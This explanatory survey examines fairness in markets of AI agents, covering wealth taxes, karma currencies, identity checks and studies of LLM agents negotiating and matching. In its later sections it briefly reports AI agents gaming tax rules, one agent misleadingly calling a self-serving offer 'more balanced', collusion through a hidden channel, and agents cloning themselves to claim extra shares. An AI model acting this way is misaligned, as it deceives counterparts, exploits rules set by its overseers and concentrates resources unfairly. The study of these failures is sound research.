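The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no pattern of holdings can survive free exchange. His best-known example starts with whatever distribution the reader thinks is fair. A million people then each choose to pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. This breaks the original pattern, even though everyone acted freely with money that was fairly theirs. Nozick thought that keeping the pattern would mean constantly interfering with people's choices. The Fraser Institute's *How Liberty Upsets Patterns* (2023), a sympathetic summary, describes holdings as just when they result from just processes, whatever pattern they form.

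Models of exchange support the prediction well, since agents that start equal can drift far apart through patience, skill or luck alone. Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* explains that markets operating after Dworkin's auction would produce a distribution that fails the envy test, so he added a scheme of insurance against bad luck.

Hillel Steiner, whom Mack (2022) cites in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, points out that the objection counts only against maintaining a pattern over time, not against assigning holdings once at the start. It therefore applies to a tax that restores equality every night, but not to equal starting budgets.

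Supporters of the tax have answers too. The fans agreed to give up their own money, but what Chamberlain does with it may affect other people. If he bought the only stadium in town, he would have power over players who had never bought a ticket.

The example also assumes that people own their shares outright, which is questionable for tokens that an organiser creates for one purpose. If tokens expire or large balances are taxed under rules set from the start, agents earn their tokens on those terms. This reply doesn't apply to money that agents bring in from outside.

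### How high does a wealth tax have to be?

The simplest redistributive tax takes the same fraction τ of every agent's wealth and shares the revenue equally. An agent with wealth w then makes a net payment of

τ × (w − average wealth),

which is negative for anyone below the average. Every gap between two agents shrinks by the fraction τ, and so does the Gini coefficient. For five agents with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hours, a 10% tax cuts it from 0.40 to 0.36.

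Exempting poorer agents sounds fairer, but it can make the tax less effective. The table shows what happens if the first 4 hours are exempt:

| Tax | Revenue | Holdings afterwards | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 0.40 |
| 10% of everything | 2 | 1.3, 2.2, 3.1, 4, 9.4 | 0.36 |
| 10% of anything above 4 | 0.6 | 1.12, 2.12, 3.12, 4.12, 9.52 | 0.376 |
| 33% of anything above 4 | 2 | 1.4, 2.4, 3.4, 4.4, 8.4 | 0.32 |

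If the tax rate stays the same, the exemption loses so much revenue that inequality falls by less than it would without one. The exemption helps only if the rate rises to replace that revenue. Lima, Vieira and Anteneodo (2022), in *Nonlinear redistribution of wealth from a stochastic approach*, found something similar when they taxed agents repeatedly in the yard-sale model. When the payout to each agent was fixed, a higher exemption reduced inequality, though only down to a minimum. When the payout wasn't fixed, a higher exemption didn't always help. Some exemptions also split the population into two distinct classes.

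In the fair yard-sale model, any flat tax prevents one agent from ending up with everything, but a low one still leaves shares very uneven. Boghosian and colleagues fitted a formula to their numerical results:

G ≈ 1 / (1 + 2.37 × r^0.594),

where r is the strength of redistribution relative to trade. If each agent makes one deal between tax collections, r is the tax rate divided by the square of the pricing error. This gives the following rates:

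| Long-run Gini coefficient | Tax per deal with 1% errors | Tax per deal with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0023% | 0.06% |
| 0.25 | 0.015% | 0.37% |
| 0.10 | 0.09% | 2.4% |

Even these low rates can add up to a lot of tax, because software agents can make a great many deals. At one deal a second, a tax of 0.0023% per deal would collect the equivalent of all the agents' wealth about twice a day. Each further step towards equality also requires a much larger tax. Cutting the Gini coefficient from 0.50 to 0.25 takes more than six times as much redistribution, and cutting it from 0.25 to 0.10 takes six times as much again. For comparison, Boghosian and colleagues report wealth coefficients of 0.60 to 0.80 in most countries and 0.25 or less in most of the hunter-gatherer societies studied.

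### When the richer party has an advantage

If richer agents get better terms, a flat tax prevents condensation only if its rate at least matches their advantage. At lower rates, the richest agent's share of all wealth is 1 − τ/ζ, where τ is the tax rate and ζ is the advantage, measured on the same scale. If the advantage is 2% per period, the richest agent ends up with half of everything under a 1% tax, a quarter under 1.5%, 5% under 1.9%, and a negligible share under 2%.

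Once the tax is above 2%, raising it further has no effect on the top agent's share, which is already negligible, but below 2% every small cut increases that share. The share jumps at the threshold only in Moukarzel's model, where a tax slightly below it leaves one agent with everything. A designer who doesn't know how the advantage works would therefore be wise to set the tax well above the estimated threshold.

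Boghosian and colleagues let the tax rate vary with wealth and found that the threshold depends only on the rate the richest agent actually pays. If a loophole cuts that agent's rate to 1% while everyone else pays 5%, the agent can still end up with half of all the wealth.

Condensation takes time, which gives designers a chance to respond. In the same model, the top agent's share c changes at the rate

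c × [ζ(1 − c) − τ].

With an advantage of 2% and a tax of 1%, an agent that holds 1% of all wealth needs about 390 periods to reach 25%. Reversing the concentration is also slow. If the top agent holds half of all wealth and the tax rises to 1.5%, its share takes about 220 periods to fall to 30%.

### Agents that respond to the tax

In these models, agents trade just as much whatever the tax, and total wealth never changes. In reality, a high tax may lead agents to work less or hide what they have.

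The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, was an early attempt to include such reactions. Simulated workers gathered materials and built houses for income, while a planner set the tax rate for each income bracket. The workers and the planner were both trained by reinforcement learning. The planner's taxes scored about 16% higher on equality multiplied by productivity than taxes set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez.

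The workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. This saves tax when the rate falls as income rises. For example, a tax might take 40% of the first 100 earned in each period and 10% of anything above that. A worker that earns 100 in each of two periods pays 80 in total, while one that earns nothing and then 200 pays 50. The simulated workers were far simpler than today's language-model agents, which could probably find such loopholes by reading the rules.

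### Currencies that money can't buy

Equal token budgets stay equal only if users can't buy tokens with outside money. Suppose 100 users have 100 tokens each, and one wealthy user pays 49 others for theirs. That user now has half of all the tokens. The sellers may be happy because they wanted the money more, but the computing power is no longer evenly divided.

Tomašev and colleagues discuss community currencies, including some that people can exchange for ordinary money only in small amounts or not at all. A separate currency could stop a crash among fast-trading agents from spreading to the rest of the economy. But a complete ban on exchange would hurt a poor user who has no use for computing power and would rather have cash.

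Karma is a currency of this kind that agents earn by giving way. When two agents want the same slot, both bid karma, and the winner pays its bid to the loser. Suppose the film and weather agents have 10 karma each. The film agent has a deadline and bids 6, and the weather agent bids 2. The film agent gets the slot and has 4 karma left, while the weather agent has 16. When a storm comes, the weather agent can outbid the film agent.

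Karma therefore gives priority to urgent needs without letting the same agent win every time. Tomašev and colleagues write that early studies by Elokda and colleagues suggest karma auctions can work well if agents think ahead and understand what they give up by yielding. An agent that spends all its karma on its first request will lose the next few. Karma does little for an agent whose needs are always urgent, since that agent soon runs out of it, and it's useless to an agent that won't return.

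Designers can go wrong by treating such a currency as money. Budish describes a course allocation system at several universities in which students bid points and the highest bidders for each course got the seats. In his example, Alice has 1,000 points and bids 700, 200, 50 and 50 on four courses. The lowest winning bids are 900, 250, 100 and 75. Alice could have got her favourite course and the third one for exactly 1,000 points. Instead, she gets no courses and keeps all her points, which are worthless once the allocation is over.

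A better system would collect Alice's preferences and then buy her the best schedule her points can cover at the final prices. Letting agents carry points over also helps, because unspent points then have a use.

### One agent, a hundred names

All of these designs depend on counting agents correctly. Suppose 100 agents have equal shares, and one of them makes 99 copies that register as new participants. The copier then controls 100 of the 199 participants, just over half.

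The designs differ in how much a copier can gain:

| Design | What an agent gains from 99 copies |
|---|---|
| Equal budgets | Half of all tokens |
| Flat wealth tax with equal payouts | Half of every payout, without paying more tax |
| Tax with an exemption | Half of every payout, and a lower tax bill |
| Karma, with a starting balance for newcomers | Half of the starting karma |
| Karma, with newcomers starting at zero | Nothing at first, but more chances to be paid for yielding |
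| Rewards in proportion to holdings | Nothing |

An agent can exploit a flat tax with equal payouts by registering extra names. If 100 agents have 100 tokens each, a 10% tax raises 1,000 tokens, and each agent pays 10 and gets 10 back. If one agent adds 99 names, each of the 199 names gets about 5. That agent still pays 10 but collects about 503, while every other agent loses about 5. An exemption makes the problem worse, because if the first 100 tokens under each name are exempt, an agent with 1,000 tokens can split them between ten names and pay nothing.

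Rewards in proportion to holdings, as in proof of stake, give agents no reason to split their coins among accounts, because an agent with ten coins has the same chance of winning whether it keeps them under one name or ten. But they also leave existing inequality in place. Any rule that treats small accounts more generously than large ones gives large holders a reason to divide their holdings. Designers who want more even shares therefore have to work out who owns which account.

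Charging a fee for each name doesn't solve the problem of agents registering copies to get extra tokens. Suppose an organiser divides 10,000 tokens equally among 100 agents. An agent that adds one copy gets about 198 tokens instead of 100, so the fee has to be about 98 to make copying pointless. But an honest agent would then also pay 98 to receive 100. A useful check has to let an agent register once easily while making it difficult to register again.

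### Identity checks and shares per person

Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, which verifies that an account belongs to a unique human. Their two examples are BrightID, which checks a person's connections to other verified people, and Worldcoin, which scans the iris and turns the pattern into a code. An agent could then use cryptography to prove that its user is registered without revealing who the user is.

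Each approach has drawbacks. A check based on connections may exclude people who know few verified users, and a group of fraudsters might vouch for one another. An iris scan requires people to reach a device and trust whoever runs it. A check that costs $5 per person makes little sense for a single share worth $3, but it could be worthwhile for a share that people receive every month.

Once shares belong to people, copying an agent brings no extra budget, because a user with six agents still has only one share to divide among them. But a user can pay other people to register and hand over their accounts. If 49 out of 100 people accept, the buyer controls half the shares, even though every account belongs to a real and unique person. Preventing this requires monitoring how people use their accounts, which reduces their privacy.

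One share per account can also be unfair when accounts represent groups. In *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*, Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen give the example of two food banks that serve populations of different sizes. If one feeds 300 people and the other feeds 100, equal budgets give the smaller one three times as much per person. Budgets of 75 and 25 would correct this, but each food bank would then have a reason to exaggerate how many people it serves.

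Shares per person also leave nothing for agents that work for no one, such as the independent agents that Tomašev and colleagues expect to operate alongside personal assistants. Giving each of these agents its own share would bring back the copying problem, since a copy would have as good a claim as the original. The organiser could instead give one share to each distinct goal, but an agent could then gain shares by making copies with slightly different goals.

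## Can market rules or the agents' own training make outcomes fairer?

Equal budgets and taxes change what agents hold. A designer can instead change what agents know about each other, how they find partners or what they are trained to want. Several of these changes increase agents' total gains from dealing with each other, but fewer divide those gains more evenly.

### When everyone knows everyone's limit

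Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that worthwhile trades can fail when traders don't know what the good is worth to each other, so agents might do better when this information is public. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this with ten language models. In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers each had one chance to name a price for a single unit. A program paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest. If a pair's bid was at least as high as its ask, the two traded at the midpoint.

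Under coarse disclosure, each agent knew its own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked. Under full disclosure, it also knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows how much of the maximum possible gain some of the models achieved.

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
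| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full disclosure lowered total gains for nine of the ten models. The agents still formed pairs that could have produced over 99% of the possible gains, but many of those pairs named incompatible prices.

Suppose a seller's cost is 20 and a buyer values the good at 80. A seller that doesn't know the buyer's limit risks losing the sale each time it raises its price, so it might ask for 35. If the buyer is equally cautious and bids 65, they trade at 50. Once each knows the other's limit, the seller can see that the buyer would still gain at 70, and the buyer can see that the seller would still profit at 30. If the seller then asks for 70 and the buyer bids 30, they don't trade and neither gains anything.

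Each agent now knows how much it could demand, but not which price the other will name. Any price from 20 to 80 would work if both chose it. Agents that could revise their prices might avoid much of this loss. Erdogan and colleagues also ran every model with low reasoning effort, so agents that reason more might do better.

### Who gets the gains

The auction figures measure total gains, not how the agents divided them. In a smaller test with four models, when only the buyers or only the sellers knew the exact numbers, that side got a larger share of the gains.

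Bargaining between one buyer and one seller gives clearer evidence about division, because every agreement creates the same total gain. Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreement by the formula

4 × (seller's share) × (buyer's share),

which is 1 for an equal split and 0 if one side gets everything. When GPT-5.1 agents could exchange four messages, full disclosure raised their rate of agreement from 70% to 93%. But the average score of those agreements fell from 0.84, which corresponds to a 70–30 split, to 0.24, which corresponds to about 94–6.

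The side that opened usually got the larger share. If only two messages are allowed, the first agent makes an offer and the second can only accept or reject it. With full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the gain when they opened and 0.4% when they responded. A seller that opened half the time would average about 49%, so a platform could remove much of this inequality by alternating who opens or choosing the opener at random.

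Allowing more messages also helped. With full disclosure, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 (equivalent to a 64–36 split) with six. Grok 4.7 was an exception. Its sellers still got 98.7% when they opened a six-message negotiation.

A smaller total can also come with more even shares. In one kind of market that Erdogan and colleagues built, Agent A has two units of X and one of Y, and Agent B has the reverse. A values X at 5 and Y at 95, while B values X at 55 and Y at 45. They could trade in two ways:

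| Deal | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 2 X for 2 Y | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| A gives 2 X for 1 Y | 85 | 65 | 150 |

If B knows A's exact values, it can see that A would still gain from the second deal. In markets where B had more room to bargain like this, full disclosure raised the gain of GPT-6 Sol agents in B's position by 11.1% of the maximum total and cut A's by 22.5%. This probably made the shares more even, because B gains less than A from the deal with the highest total.

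Disclosing exact values helped more when the agents had more goods to consider. With ten goods, full disclosure raised total gains for nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's rose from 64% to 80% of the maximum. The best disclosure rule therefore depends on the market, the model, and whether the designer cares more about total gains or how they are divided.

### Matching without prices

Some markets, such as school admissions, match participants without prices. The best-known method is deferred acceptance. Each applicant applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants try their next choice, and a school can drop the applicant it has kept if one it ranks higher applies. The process ends when there are no more rejections.

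If everyone reports their true preferences, the result is stable, meaning no applicant and school would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Applicants also can't gain by lying.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared several matching methods with free negotiation, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five agents on each side, and everyone knew everyone's preferences. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting. Negotiation produced one in at most 60% of trials when the program assigned conversation partners at random. Negotiation worked better when applicants chose whom to talk to, though the stable share was still mostly below 70%, and reached 99% or 100% in only three settings.

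The agents also reported their preferences truthfully more often than people did. In two sets of preferences that an earlier experiment had used with human subjects, about 95% of agents were truthful under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% of people.

Under another method, once used by Boston's public schools, each acceptance is final. Suppose Ann's first choice prefers another student, and her second choice prefers her over its other applicants. If she ranks the schools honestly, her second choice may fill its place before she applies there. She does better by listing that school first, which takes the place from another student. Under deferred acceptance, the school would drop the other student when Ann applied, so she has no need to lie.

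Hoshino and colleagues found that agents often misreported under the Boston method and that many gained at others' expense. A method that rewards honesty could therefore reduce the advantage of an agent that is better at strategy. Their experiment didn't test this directly, because all the agents in each market used the same model.

The researchers measured stability and efficiency but not inequality, and a stable match can strongly favor one side. Suppose Worker 1 prefers Firm X and Worker 2 prefers Firm Y, but X prefers Worker 2 and Y prefers Worker 1. If the workers apply, both get their first choice and both firms get their last. If the firms make the offers, the reverse happens.

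### Training agents to dislike inequality

Designers can also change what the agents want. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model that economists had used to explain fairness in people. Among N agents, an agent with reward rᵢ is trained as if it had received

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

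The first sum covers agents that have more, so α measures something like envy. The second covers agents that have less, so β measures something like guilt. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

If the five agents sharing a computing cluster have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hours, these settings reduce the ten-hour agent's reward only slightly, to 9.6. The one-hour agent's reward falls to −17.75, so it has a strong reason to narrow the gap, even by making others poorer.

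Agents in the games earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals of reward that gradually fade. Each reward therefore counts over many steps, so even a small β matters. If the total fades by 5% per step, an apple that only one agent eats counts as 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, or 20 apples. With β = 0.05, the guilt adds up to 0.05 × 20 = 1, which cancels the reward for eating the apple.

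Guilt worked best in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river, and the group collected many more apples. Envy worked best in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. Even one envious agent could protect the supply by fining the others, but the group lost much of its reward to fines.

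### When the agents aren't alike

Comparing raw rewards can backfire if some agents naturally earn more. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Harvest in which half the agents earned 1.5 points per apple and half earned 0.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners were penalized so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under a related method, the low earners attacked the high earners, which narrowed the gap without helping anyone.

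Demir and colleagues fixed this by measuring each agent's success against its own best and worst results so far. They also gave some agents larger fairness penalties than others and let agents learn from their neighbors how the rest were doing. Both types then cooperated. But rewards can still be unequal under this kind of fairness. If every agent picks ten apples, half of them get 15 points each and the other half get 5, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

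Another approach gives all the agents one shared goal. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), one baseline gives every agent the group's average reward. This encourages agents to raise the total, whoever receives it. They would prefer rewards of 10 and 2 to rewards of 5 and 5, because the total is 12 instead of 10.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained agents to maximise a sum that gives less weight to gains by agents whose expected rewards are already high. One version adds up the logarithms of the expected rewards, which ranks outcomes by the product of those rewards. It therefore prefers 5 and 5 to 10 and 2, because 5 × 5 is more than 10 × 2. In Harvest and Cleanup, this training lowered the Gini coefficient with little or no loss of apples, although learning became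 unstable when the researchers put too much weight on the poorest agents.

This is the most direct evidence that training can reduce inequality, but all the agents shared one objective, so they would fail Lee and colleagues' test of independence.

It may be harder to train language models to be fair. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found in *Fair Like Us?* that language models tend to prefer stricter fairness rules than people do, yet behave more selfishly. The models' judgements also varied with how the researchers presented the information, and the researchers had difficulty aligning them with people's judgements by fine-tuning on current datasets.

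### Letting agents decide what is fair

Agents with different values could write their own rules instead. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) formed groups of 4, 10 and 30 agents, all running Llama 3.1. Some groups shared one outlook, such as valuing security and tradition, while others mixed several. After 25 rounds of conversation, each agent proposed two rules for a constitution. More diverse groups produced more creative principles and had more stable values, but extreme differences made groups unstable. The agents had no resources to divide and didn't vote, so the experiment doesn't show whether their rules would have produced fairer shares.

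Agents may also represent a narrower range of values than the people they act for. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Alignment*, 2026) asked agents representing five national cultures to answer a survey of values. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average difference between agents was at most 36.1 when all five ran on the same model, compared with 44.1 between the typical answers of people from those countries. The agents became more alike when they saw one another's answers. In a test with a public budget, more diverse groups spread the money over a wider range of priorities. That could help people with unusual needs, but it doesn't necessarily divide the money more equally.

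In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two agents negotiated over how to divide scarce hospital resources, such as three intensive-care beds and two ventilators, among eight patients. One agent followed an ethical theory, such as helping the worst-off first. The other either had no such guidance or was told to favour certain groups over those with the greatest medical need.

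After three rounds, the agents' joint plan could meet standards of fairness that neither agent's own plan met. The ethical agent restored some care to patients the biased agent had neglected, but didn't fully change the biased agent's position.

No plan could satisfy every ethical theory, because the theories imply different divisions. Chaki and colleagues give the example of sharing a cake. Alex enjoys each extra slice more than the last, while Eli only wants to be included. Maximising total enjoyment favours giving Alex a very large piece, but a rule that protects the worst-off person has to leave something for everyone.

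The agents in the hospital experiment were dividing things among other people. They might be less willing to compromise if a fairer plan reduced their own share.

### Higher totals or fairer shares

The evidence for these methods is uneven:

| Method | Effect on total gains | Effect on how even the shares are |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding exact values in one-round auctions | Higher for nine of ten models | Not shown to make them more even |
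| Allowing more messages when values are public | Higher if more talks succeed | More even for several models |
| Deferred acceptance instead of negotiation | More stable matches | Not measured |
| Guilt or envy | More apples, but envy can lead to heavy fines | Can backfire if agents differ |
| A shared fairness objective | Little or no loss | Lower Gini coefficient |
| Negotiation with an ethical agent | Not the main aim | Can be fairer to third parties |

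Ng and Shen's neutral mediator also raises total gains, and Hsing and colleagues' seed agents raised cooperation, but neither result shows that shares became more even. In Chiu and colleagues' simulations, however, inequality was lower when a market offered more types of job, especially if each agent could take many jobs at once.

### Fair agents among hard bargainers

Fairness training works best when every agent receives it. In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem only when most of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since a selfish agent can stay in the orchard while the guilty ones clean the river.

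Envy gives an agent some protection from unfair deals, because a partner that knows the agent will refuse them has reason to offer more. If two agents get nothing when they disagree, Hughes and colleagues' formula makes an agent with α = 1 refuse any share below a third, and one with α = 5 refuse any share below 45%. But if the partner doesn't know the agent's minimum and offers less, both get nothing.

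Agents can also appeal to fairness to get a larger share. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they agreed on a more even deal. An agent trained to be fair therefore also needs to check what others tell it. Secret agreements are harder to check. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), collusion through a hidden channel concentrated rewards among some of the agents.

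Owners may have reason to deploy hard bargainers even if they would all be better off with fair agents. Suppose two fair agents split a gain of 100 equally, but a hard bargainer dealing with a fair agent gets 70 of it. When two hard bargainers meet, half their talks fail, so each gets 25 on average.

| | Against a fair agent | Against a hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| Fair agent gets | 50 | 30 |
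| Hard bargainer gets | 70 | 25 |

If every other agent is fair, an owner gains by switching to a hard bargainer. If owners keep switching to whichever type does better, the market settles when four agents in five are hard bargainers. Everyone then averages 34 instead of 50.

The incentive may be weaker in practice, since aggressive instructions made no clear difference to prices in Project Deal. But owners with more at stake might train agents specifically to bargain hard.

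### Traders who can leave

A platform could require every agent to follow fair rules, but agents that expect to lose from the rules may leave. Suppose five traders would gain 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on a platform without rules. A stricter platform takes half of each trader's gain and shares the money equally. The top trader keeps 5 and receives 2, for a total of 7, so it leaves for the platform where it can gain 10. The payment to each remaining trader then falls to 1.25, so the trader that gains 4 would end up with 3.25 and leaves too. This continues until only the trader that gains 1 is left.

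Traders are less likely to leave if their partners stay. If the top trader could gain only 6 elsewhere because most of its customers remained on the strict platform, it would do better to stay and keep 7. A large platform can therefore enforce stricter rules than a small one, and a law that covers every platform would leave traders with fewer places to go. Rules that raise everyone's gains, such as better disclosure requirements, also give traders less reason to leave.

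Stable matching addresses a similar problem, because no pair can do better by leaving the system together. Even when both firms in the earlier example get their last choice, neither can find a willing partner outside the system. Hoshino and colleagues cite research showing that early offers and informal deals became less common after some labour markets and school systems adopted stable methods.
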